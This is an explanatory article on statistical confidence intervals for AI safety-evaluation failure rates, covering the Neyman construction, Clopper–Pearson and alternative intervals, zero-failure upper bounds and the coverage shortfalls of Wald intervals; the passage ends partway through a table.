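# Finite-sample confidence sets for AI failure rates and their coverage across prompt subgroups

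## What does an AI evaluation estimate when it reports a failure rate?

In a safety evaluation of a language model, an evaluator sends the model a set of prompts and counts how many responses break a rule, for example by giving usable instructions for a crime. The share of responses that fail is an estimate of the failure rate, which is the probability that a response to a prompt drawn from a stated population counts as a failure under a stated grading rule. The share usually differs from the rate because the evaluator tries only some of the prompts that people might send and often sees only one of the many responses the model might give to each.

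A confidence set shows how far the true failure rate could plausibly be from the observed rate. It contains every value of the true rate that the data do not reject at a chosen level. For a single rate, it is usually an interval, such as 10% to 20%. Many textbook intervals rely on an approximation that becomes accurate only as the sample grows. The coverage guarantee of a finite-sample confidence set holds at any sample size, provided the assumed model of the data is right.

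The guarantee matters because many benchmarks are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark that then had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. The current version has 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Safety benchmarks can also have small categories. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 400, but *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) lists seven categories that range from 100 requests about copyright to 22 about general harm.

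### From prompts to a count

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and red teams report an attack success rate, which is a failure rate seen from the attacker's side. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write out the chain behind that number. It starts with a population of harmful requests, which they treat as a probability distribution D. The evaluator assembles a sample of prompts to stand in for D. A system L then responds to each prompt P under a configuration φ, which includes its system prompt, its limit on output length and its temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words). A judge J, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks the response 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Last comes a rule for combining the marks. With one response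 per prompt, the sample share estimates

α = Pr[ J(L(P; φ); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

Only L in this expression is the model. An evaluator who changes D, φ or J can change α while the model's weights stay exactly as they were. (Chouldechova and colleagues also separate J from the criterion it stands in for, since a judge that makes mistakes can bias the rate.)

The rule for combining repeated responses can by itself turn a low failure rate into a high one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attack methods in which one method got 392 tries at each request and the other got one. If one response to a request fails with probability 0.01, then at least one of 392 independent responses fails with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a high temperature with no attack method,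 and 83% of the requests still produced at least one failure. The rate per response and the rate per 50 tries are both reasonable measures, but they should not be compared with each other.

Randomness in the responses matters even when the evaluator tries each prompt only once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a model may refuse a request on one run and comply on another, and that a single run per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. The mean flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to get steadier scores, because the change alters the model's behaviour and can shift the expected score. The score would then describe the model at a setting that users may never get.

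A reported failure rate also depends on the instructions given to the judge. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. A single judge model then graded the same responses under twelve wordings of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was closest to the truth.

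Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of judge model mattered more than the wording. On 141 prompt-and-response pairs from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the panel of three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. The conflict with Zhang is smaller than these figures suggest, because another 12.4% of the variance came from wordings that affected some judges more than others, and Zhang's 24-point range is the gap between the two most extreme wordings for the most sensitive model.

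*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the choices of which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. It deals mainly with capability tests, but the term applies equally well to safety tests, and a failure rate is almost impossible to interpret without its protocol. The guide also tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

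### The same benchmark, two failure rates

Even with a fixed protocol, a failure rate can refer to different sets of prompts. The fixed-set rate is the failure rate on exactly the prompts in a benchmark. The population rate is the failure rate over the wider population those prompts represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the same two targets as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The error rate is one minus the accuracy, so an interval for one converts directly into an interval for the other.

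Both rates are unknown, though for different reasons. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model fails on prompt i. The fixed-set rate is the average of the pᵢ over the benchmark, and an evaluator is unsure of it only because a few runs do not reveal each pᵢ. The population rate, μ, is the average of pᵢ over all the prompts that could have been in the benchmark, and here the luck of which prompts got in adds a second source of error. For one response to one randomly drawn prompt, the variance splits into two parts:

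μ(1 − μ) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ between prompts.

A confidence interval for the population failure rate has to account for variation in both the model's responses and the sample of prompts. An interval for the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts only has to account for variation in the responses, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same prompts.

The sampling noise in a failure rate depends on whether the rate describes a fixed set of prompts or the population they came from. In an example adapted from Ye (2026), *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, 10 of 100 prompts always produce a failure and the other 90 never do. Every rerun gives exactly 10 failures, so the fixed-set rate has no sampling noise. But if the evaluator drew 100 new prompts from a large population with the same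 mix, the number of failures would vary with a standard deviation of 3, and counts of 6 or 14 would not be unusual.

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows the GPQA-Diamond results for some of the models. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then truthfully report that one model beat another on the benchmark, but lack firm evidence that it would do so on similar questions.

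The usual shortcut divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. In NIST's comparison, this gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that here treats each question's difficulty as a random draw. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required extra assumptions about the data.

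In the same analysis, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made of word problems about small tables and the other of logical arguments to check for validity. On the table task, the models were more consistent from run to run on a given question, but their performance varied more between questions. The choice of questions therefore matters more for the table task, and the number of runs for the logic task.

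Repeated runs make it easy to get the interval wrong for both targets at once. With N prompts and R runs of each, write B for the variance of pᵢ between prompts and W for the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance of the overall score is then

- (B + W/R)/N if the target is the population rate,
- W/(NR) if the target is the fixed-set rate,
- (B + W)/(NR) according to an analyst who pools all the runs as if they were NR separate prompts.

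The pooled figure is too small for the population rate because it divides the between-prompt variance, B, by the number of runs, R, and rerunning prompts can't make up for having few of them. It is too large for the fixed-set rate because it includes B at all. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors using 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs of each problem. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems (a median factor of 2.05) and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set (1.96). Most of the variation was between problems, since on average 79.7% of them had the same result on all five runs.

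Which rate to report depends on the claim. Ye recommends the fixed-set rate for results on a published benchmark or for a comparison of two models on the same problems, and the population rate when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. Miller takes the population view throughout, treating the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a hypothetical, unseen "super-population". Claims about safety in use nearly always call for the population rate, because they concern more than the particular requests tested. But benchmark authors seldom choose prompts at random. Zhou and colleagues say they did not, having picked their problems because they were the most recent, and they call the population reading an idealisation.

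### Independence, exchangeability and coverage

An interval for the population rate requires an assumption about how the sample was drawn. The simplest is independent sampling, in which each prompt is a separate random draw from the same population and the outcomes on different prompts are independent. With one response per prompt, each outcome has the same probability μ of being a failure, even if prompts differ in difficulty, and the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard finite-sample interval for a rate, relies on this assumption. Groups of related prompts, such as ten translations of one request, violate it.

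Observations are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one population, because exchangeable observations can depend on each other. Suppose a provider tosses a coin and then routes all of an evaluator's requests to one of two versions of a model, with failure rates of 1% and 9%. The outcomes are exchangeable because no position in the sequence is special. They are also dependent, since three failures among the first ten prompts would point strongly to the worse version and so raise the probability of a failure on the eleventh. As the sample grows, the evaluator's estimate will settle near 1% or 9%, rather than near the 5% average over the coin toss.

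Coverage is the probability, over repeated samples, that the confidence set contains the true value. The nominal level is the coverage that a method is meant to have, such as 95%. Suppose the true population rate is 5% and a thousand teams each draw their own 150 prompts, run the same protocol and compute an interval by the same method. If the coverage is 95%, about 950 of the intervals will contain 5%. The teams whose intervals miss it cannot tell this from their own data.

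The target rate determines what changes when an evaluation is repeated. Each repetition uses new prompts if the target is the population rate, but only the responses change if it is the fixed-set rate. An interval with the right coverage for the population rate can therefore be wider than the fixed-set rate requires, and one with the right coverage for the fixed-set rate can miss the population rate much more often than its confidence level allows.

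A 95% Bayesian credible interval contains the rate with probability 95%, given the data and a prior distribution the analyst chose beforehand. A 95% confidence interval needs no prior. Bowyer and colleagues explain that its 95% is how often intervals built by the same method would contain the rate over repeated samples, not the probability that one particular interval contains it.

### An example with 200 prompts

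In an invented evaluation with 200 prompts and one response to each, the judge marks 8 responses as failures. Before the test, the evaluator sorted the prompts into three prompt subgroups. A prompt subgroup is a set of prompts that share a feature the evaluator chose before seeing any results, such as language, harm category or attack style.

| Prompt subgroup | Prompts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
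| Direct requests | 120 | 1 |
| Role-play prompts | 60 | 2 |
| Prompts in a less common language | 20 | 5 |
| All prompts | 200 | 8 |

Five of the eight failures come from the smallest subgroup. The rate in the bottom row estimates a population rate only if the population contains the three kinds of prompt in roughly the same proportions as the sample. Each of the other rows estimates the failure rate for one kind of prompt, and the estimate for the less common language is based on 20 responses.

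## How does the Neyman construction turn a count of failures into a confidence set?

The invented evaluation produced 8 failures in 200 prompts, an observed rate of 4%. An evaluator can find which population rates are consistent with that count by using a method Jerzy Neyman published in 1937 in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability*. Neyman treated the true value as a fixed constant and looked for a procedure that gives correct statements about it with a known frequency, whatever that value is.

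Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts independently and collects one response to each. Write μ for the true population rate, θ for any candidate value of it, and X for the number of failures. If the rate were θ, the count would follow the binomial distribution:

P_θ(X = k) = C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. A 95% confidence set then takes three steps.

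1. For every candidate rate θ from 0 to 1, choose a set A(θ) of counts with a total probability of at least 95% when the rate is θ. These are the accepted counts for θ. Any other count leads the evaluator to reject θ.
2. Run the evaluation and record the observed count, x.
3. Keep every θ for which x is an accepted count. The rates that remain form the confidence set, S(x).

The proof that this works is short. By step 3, a rate θ belongs to S(x) exactly when x belongs to A(θ). That is true of the unknown rate μ as well, so

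P_μ( μ ∈ S(X) ) = P_μ( X ∈ A(μ) ) ≥ 0.95.

The left side is the coverage at μ, and the inequality on the right is the requirement from step 1. The evaluator doesn't know μ, but the requirement is met at every candidate rate, so it is met at the true one. The argument uses no large-sample approximation and no prior distribution over rates. It relies on the binomial formula, and if that formula is wrong for the data, 95% coverage no longer follows.

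*Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (Dalmasso, Masserano and colleagues, 2021) states the result for any unknown parameter. If we test each possible value with a test that wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time, the values we don't reject form a 95% confidence set. The same logic therefore applies when we can't write down the probabilities and have to get them from a simulator.

Neyman's own version adds two conditions that make the set an interval. Every possible data set must be accepted for at least one candidate value, and data accepted at two values must also be accepted at every value between them. One of his examples breaks the first condition. Two numbers come from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown maximum, and the rule accepts only pairs in which both numbers are close to the maximum. A pair such as 0.1 and 1.9 may then fit no maximum, which leaves the confidence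 set empty. The coverage is still right because empty sets count among the permitted misses, but a reader who gets an empty set learns nothing about the maximum.

The guarantee holds across different evaluations as well as repetitions of the same one. Neyman considered a statistician who faces a thousand different problems, each with its own parameter and distribution, and showed that the share of correct statements still approaches the nominal level. He suggested that readers test this by using a table of random numbers to construct 400 intervals at a nominal level of 75%. In 155 cases the true value was 1, in 190 it was 30, and in the rest it took other values. He expected between 69% and 81% of the intervals to be correct, however the reader changed the mix of true values. Al Kadhim, Prosper and Prosper (2023) likewise describe the guarantee as applying to a large collection of statements,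 which can be of different kinds. An organisation that publishes 95% intervals for many models and harms can therefore expect at least 95% of them to be right in the long run, if it publishes all of them rather than only the striking ones.

### Ten prompts, worked through

Step 1 leaves open which counts to accept. The most common choice is the equal-tailed test. It rejects θ if, under θ, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is 2.5% or less. With ten prompts, it accepts the following counts.

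| Candidate rate | Accepted numbers of failures | Probability of an accepted count |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 to 2 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 0 to 3 | 98.7% |
| 20% | 0 to 5 | 99.4% |
| 30% | 0 to 6 | 98.9% |
| 40% | 1 to 7 | 98.2% |
| 50% | 2 to 8 | 97.9% |

If the failure rate is 10%, the probability of four or more failures is 1.3%, so the test rejects that rate when four or more occur. The probability of three or more is 7.0%, so the test accepts the rate when three occur.

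Before the test, an evaluator reads across each row of the table to find the failure counts accepted for that rate. After the test, the evaluator reads down the column for the observed count, and the confidence set contains every rate for which that count is accepted. If one of the ten prompts fails, the set includes the rates from 5% to 40%, because 1 is an accepted count for each of them, but excludes 50%. Testing every rate instead of these six gives an interval from 0.25% to 44.5%.

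The right-hand column is also the coverage at each rate, and every entry is well above 95% because failures come in whole numbers. With ten prompts and a true rate of 10%, the counts 0, 1 and 2 have a total probability of 93.0%, which is too little. Adding 3, which has a probability of 5.7%, takes the total to 98.7%. Leaving out 3 and including every larger count instead gives only 94.3%. Any rule that meets the 95% requirement must therefore cover a true rate of 10% at least 98.7% of the time.

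Randomisation would remove the excess. At a candidate rate of 10%, the evaluator could always accept counts of 0, 1 and 2 and randomly accept 3 about 35% of the time, which would make the total acceptance probability exactly 95%. Hardly anyone does this, since two evaluators with identical data could then report different intervals.

Neyman's 1937 paper requires coverage equal to the nominal level, which is possible for continuous measurements. For counts, statisticians replaced "equal to" with "at least". Feldman and Cousins (1998) date that convention to the 1930s in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* and call the resulting excess coverage unfortunate, "not a virtue". They argue that someone who wants more than 90% coverage should choose a higher confidence level rather than rely on a 90% interval that overcovers. But according to *The cost of using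 exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require intervals whose coverage never falls below the nominal level, and binomial data suit such intervals because analysts can often be sure that the model is accurate. These intervals are wider, so achieving the same precision takes more prompts.

For a safety claim, the regulators have the stronger argument, at least when the evaluator must choose one method before knowing the failure rate. A method whose coverage averages 95% across possible rates can still have lower coverage at the model's actual rate.

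### The Clopper–Pearson interval

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson applied the equal-tailed rule to a binomial rate in 1934, producing what is now called the Clopper-Pearson interval. Each endpoint solves an equation, so we can find the interval without testing thousands of candidate rates one at a time.

As θ rises, high counts become more probable and low counts less so. A candidate rate is therefore too low for the data when P_θ(X ≥ x) is at or below 2.5%, and the lower limit θ_L is the rate at which this probability equals 2.5%. In the same way, the upper limit θ_U is the rate at which P_θ(X ≤ x) equals 2.5%:

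- P(X ≥ x) = 0.025 when the rate is θ_L,
- P(X ≤ x) = 0.025 when the rate is θ_U.

With no failures, the first equation has no solution and the lower limit is 0. With failures on every prompt, the upper limit is 1.

A small trick turns both equations into a formula. Give each prompt a random number between 0 and 1, and call the response a failure if its number is at most θ. Each response then fails with probability θ, as it should. There are at least x failures exactly when the x-th smallest of the n numbers is at most θ. The x-th smallest of n such numbers follows a standard distribution called the beta distribution, with parameters x and n − x + 1. So the probability of at least x failures is the probability that a beta variable is at most θ, and

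- θ_L is the 2.5th percentile of the Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution,
- θ_U is the 97.5th percentile of the Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution.

*Basic Statistical Methods*, an online textbook, gives the limits in the same form, and most spreadsheets and statistical packages can compute them in one line.

For 8 failures in 200 prompts, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(8, 193) and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(9, 192), which gives an interval from 1.74% to 7.73%. The interval extends 3.7 points above the observed 4% but only 2.3 points below, as expected for a rate close to zero. For the less common language, with 5 failures in 20 prompts, the observed rate is 25%, but the data allow rates from 8.7% to 49.1%.

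*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur's Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%, and recomputing it gives the same limits. The rate per response cannot be calculated because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

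### Other ways to choose the accepted counts

Feldman and Cousins stress that the analyst may use any rule for choosing the accepted counts, not just the equal-tailed one, so long as the observed data don't influence the choice of rule. Neyman looked for a rule that is less likely than any other to keep each wrong value. He proved that none exists for most common continuous distributions, because a rule that is better at excluding values that are too high is worse at excluding some that are too low. Three alternatives to the equal-tailed rule have become well known.

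In 1954, Theodore Sterne proposed accepting the most probable counts first at each candidate rate and stopping once their total probability reaches 95%. This accepts as few counts as possible. Feldman and Cousins describe the same idea for Poisson counts (a model for the number of rare events in a fixed period) and attribute it to Crow and Gardner. The drawback is that the resulting set of rates can have gaps, which analysts usually fill in, making the interval slightly longer.

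Helge Blaker's rule, from 2000, compares tail probabilities instead of the probabilities of single counts. It assigns each count the smaller of two probabilities, that of a count at least as high and that of a count at least as low. It then accepts the counts with the largest values, again until their total probability reaches 95%. The resulting interval always lies within the Clopper–Pearson interval, and its coverage never falls below the nominal level.

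Feldman and Cousins rank counts by a likelihood ratio. They divide the probability of each count k at the candidate rate θ by its probability at the rate that fits k best, which is k/n for a binomial count. They then accept the counts with the highest ratios. With 200 prompts and a candidate rate of 1.6%, zero failures has a probability of 4.0% and eight failures has a probability of 1.1%, so Sterne's rule ranks zero higher. But zero failures would be certain at its best-fitting rate, 0%, so its ratio is 0.040. Eight failures has a probability of about 14% at its best-fitting rate, 4%, which makes its ratio 0.075, so Feldman and Cousins's rule accepts eight failures before zero.

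The four rules give these 95% intervals with 200 prompts.

| Rule | 8 failures | No failures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed (Clopper–Pearson) | 1.74% to 7.73% | 0% to 1.83% |
| Sterne | 1.88% to 7.68% | 0% to 1.88% |
| Blaker | 1.78% to 7.57% | 0% to 1.78% |
| Feldman and Cousins | 1.48% to 7.46% | 0% to 1.53% |

For 8 failures, Sterne's and Blaker's intervals are about 3% shorter than Clopper–Pearson's, while Feldman and Cousins's is no shorter but covers lower rates. For zero failures, Sterne's upper limit is slightly higher than Clopper–Pearson's, and Feldman and Cousins's is much lower. None of these differences would change a decision about a model with a measured rate of 4%. An evaluator gains more from adding a few dozen prompts than from choosing the best rule. Clopper–Pearson is also practical because readers recognise it and can check it in a spreadsheet.

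It also has a property the other three lack: each end of the interval is a valid bound by itself. The true rate lies above the upper limit in at most 2.5% of samples and below the lower limit in at most 2.5%. The alternatives control only the total, and more of the misses may fall on one side. That matters to anyone who plans to quote just the upper limit. (Wilson and Bayesian intervals are often shorter still, but they do not promise 95% at every rate.)

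### One-sided bounds and zero failures

Safety claims often need only an upper limit. Neyman gave the example of a buyer of a batch of manufactured goods, who wants to know how high the percentage of defective items might be but has little interest in how low. To get an upper limit, the evaluator changes step 1 to reject a candidate rate only when the count is too low for it, and assigns the whole 5% to that side. For 8 failures in 200 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 7.1%, compared with 7.7% at the top of the two-sided interval.

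When there are no failures, the bound has a simple formula. The probability of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The evaluator rejects every rate for which this is below 5% and keeps the rest, so the upper bound solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05:

θ_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 200 prompts produces a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1.49%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of about one failure in 67 prompts.

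Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00, the bound is very close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it popular among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). It is always higher than the exact bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) note that it is usable even for 20 patients, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, and they concluded that a small series can show hardly anything about the safety of a technique.

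*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which none of 167 patients had a reaction, compared with a known rate of 15 per 10,000. The upper bound is about 178 per 10,000 (1.8%), twelve times the known rate. If the true rate had been exactly 15 per 10,000, the chance of seeing no reactions would have been 78%, so this result could not have shown an improvement.

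Kaur makes the same calculation for AI evaluations. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a model produces no failures, for several true failure rates and numbers of prompts.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 |
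| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company with an interest in how buyers view AI testing. That interest does not affect the table, since each entry is (1 − θ)ⁿ and recomputing reproduces the values. Recomputing also reproduces Kaur's upper bounds of 0.57% for no failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100.

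The table shows that clean results are useful but don't settle much. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, which would produce such a run only about once in 190 attempts, but it is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur also compares pairs of rates. After a clean run, the odds that a model's rate is 1% rather than 0.5% should fall by a factor of about 14, while the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% should fall by a factor of only 1.3.

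Solving the formula for the number of prompts shows that, if there are no failures, an upper bound of 1% requires 299 prompts, 0.1% requires 2,995, and 0.01% requires 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires about ten times as many prompts. These must be independent draws from the population in question, not small variations on prompts already in the set.

These are minimum numbers, and a test that uses only the minimum can easily fail a good model. Suppose a developer must show a failure rate below 1% and tests a model whose true rate is 0.1%. With 299 prompts, the model has a 74% chance of producing no failures, so it will fail the test about one time in four. With 473 prompts, the one-sided bound stays below 1% even if there is one failure, and the same model passes 92% of the time. A model with a true rate of 1% still has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the extra 174 prompts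 reduce the risk of failing a good model without changing the standard.

Upper bounds are also easy to misuse in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when someone uses it in a forecast or a decision. The article argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", and recommends putting all the available information into a prior distribution and then considering the full posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible rates given the data. Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, add that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

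With five harm categories of 100 prompts each and no failures in any, the bound for each category is 2.95%, and so is the average of the five bounds. A single calculation from all 500 prompts gives 0.60%, which is a valid bound on the average of the five rates even if they differ, because for a given average, seeing no failures is most likely when all five rates are equal. The average of the bounds is therefore nearly five times as high as it needs to be. Bounds are still reasonable to report, and the problem arises only when they are used as best estimates. Evaluators can avoid it by publishing the counts, from which others can compute whatever they need.

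### Choosing the type of interval after seeing the count

Reporting a one-sided upper bound when nothing fails and a two-sided interval otherwise does not guarantee at least 95% coverage, even though each method does when used every time.

Feldman and Cousins named this practice "flip-flopping" and calculated how it affects coverage for a continuous measurement. Their imaginary Physicist X reports a 90% upper limit if the result is less than three standard deviations above zero and a two-sided 90% interval otherwise. For some true values, 10% of results are so low that the upper limit misses the true value, and 5% are so high that the two-sided interval misses it. Together these misses reduce coverage to 85%.

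The same thing happens with failure counts, though on a smaller scale because the counts are whole numbers. With 200 prompts and a true rate just above 1.49%, about 3 failures are expected. There is an almost 5.0% chance of no failures, in which case the evaluator reports an upper bound of 1.49%, just below the true rate. There is a 1.1% chance of eight or more failures, in which case the evaluator reports a Clopper–Pearson interval with a lower limit of at least 1.74%, above the true rate. Together these errors give a miss rate of 6.1%, which stays above 5% as the true rate rises to 1.74%.

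Neither method has this problem by itself. At the same true rate, an evaluator who always reported the two-sided interval would miss only 1.1% of the time, because the interval for no failures would then extend to 1.83%. One who always reported the upper bound would miss just under 5% of the time. The excess misses come entirely from switching between the two. Step 1 of the construction requires the evaluator to fix the accepted counts for every candidate rate before seeing the data. Switching produces sets of accepted counts that nobody chose, and their total probability can be as low as 93.9%.

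A miss rate of 6.1% instead of 5% is a small error in AI evaluation, where rewording the judge's instructions can move the measured rate by many percentage points. But it is one of the few errors that an evaluator can remove just by writing down the type of interval in advance. An evaluator who expects no failures but wants a two-sided interval if there are some can use Feldman and Cousins's rule, which makes the switch automatically. With 200 prompts and no failures, its upper limit is 1.53%, only 0.04 percentage points above the one-sided bound, and its coverage stays at or above 95% whatever the count.

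## Do the usual intervals keep their promised coverage at every failure rate?

Most AI evaluations don't use the Neyman construction, and many report no interval at all. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Evaluators who report error bars usually compute them from a normal approximation, according to Bowyer and colleagues. Statisticians have proposed several replacements, and the choice among them matters most when failures are rare.

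### Six intervals for the same count

Write x for the number of failures in n independent prompts, p̂ = x/n for the observed rate, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The normal-approximation interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ).

The square root estimates the standard deviation of the observed rate, using that same observed rate in place of the unknown true one.

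Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, works out the standard deviation separately for each candidate rate θ, and keeps θ if

|p̂ − θ| ≤ z √( θ(1 − θ)/n ).

Like the Neyman construction, this tests every candidate rate, but it uses a normal approximation instead of exact binomial probabilities. Solving for θ gives the two limits:

[ x + z²/2 ± z √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²).

Because z² is close to 4, the middle of the interval is close to (x + 2)/(n + 4), as if the evaluator had seen two extra failures and two extra passes. Agresti and Coull (1998) found in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* that adding those four imaginary results and then using the Wald formula works almost as well, and recommended it for teaching.

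A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over failure rates. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely under the prior, the posterior is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, so its posterior is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval.

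The percentile bootstrap builds its interval by resampling the data instead of using a formula. A computer draws n outcomes at random from the observed ones, with replacement, and records the share of failures. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these shares.

For 200 prompts, the six methods give these 95% intervals.

| Method | 8 failures | No failures |
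|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.3% to 6.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.5% to 7.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.0% to 7.7% | 0% to 1.88% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9% to 7.4% | 0% to 1.25% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.1% to 7.7% | 0.01% to 1.82% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.7% to 7.7% | 0% to 1.83% |

(The Jeffreys row follows the usual convention of setting the lower limit to 0 when there are no failures.)

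The upper limits differ by about one percentage point when there are eight failures. With no failures, the Wald and bootstrap intervals have zero width and include only a failure rate of zero.

### Why the Wald interval fails for rare failures

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% and an evaluator tries 100 prompts. The probability of no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the Wald interval contains only 0%. One to five failures give intervals that contain 1%, and more than five almost never occur. The nominal 95% interval therefore has a coverage of about 63%.

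At any true rate θ above zero, the interval misses θ whenever there are no failures, so its coverage can't exceed 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 0.1%, that is less than 10%. The bootstrap has the same problem, since resampling 100 passes can only produce passes. For a safety evaluation, these misses are in the worse direction because the interval lies below the true rate.

A larger sample doesn't reliably improve coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the Wald interval's coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It rises slowly with the sample size to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the interval for a single failure ends at about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 trials, so the interval no longer contains the true rate when there is one failure.

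Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of failures and passes are both at least five. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can fall to 87.5% or lower in large samples even when this rule is met. An evaluator also can't check the rule, because the expected number of failures depends on the unknown failure rate.

### Correct on average over failure rates

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 values for the model's true accuracy from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and for each value they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

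At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals had a coverage of 92.5%. The bootstrap also fell short, while the Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals were close to the nominal level even in the smallest samples. The paper recommends either of those two and calls Clopper–Pearson too conservative. (A further experiment with related questions found that all the methods that assumed independence fell short.)

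The 92.5% is an average over accuracies from 0 to 100%, most of which are far from the extremes where the Wald interval fails. Agresti and Coull calculated the same average exactly in 1998 and got 92.2%. The next table compares their averages with the coverage at three failure rates, all for 100 prompts.

| Method | True rate 0.1% | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | Average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
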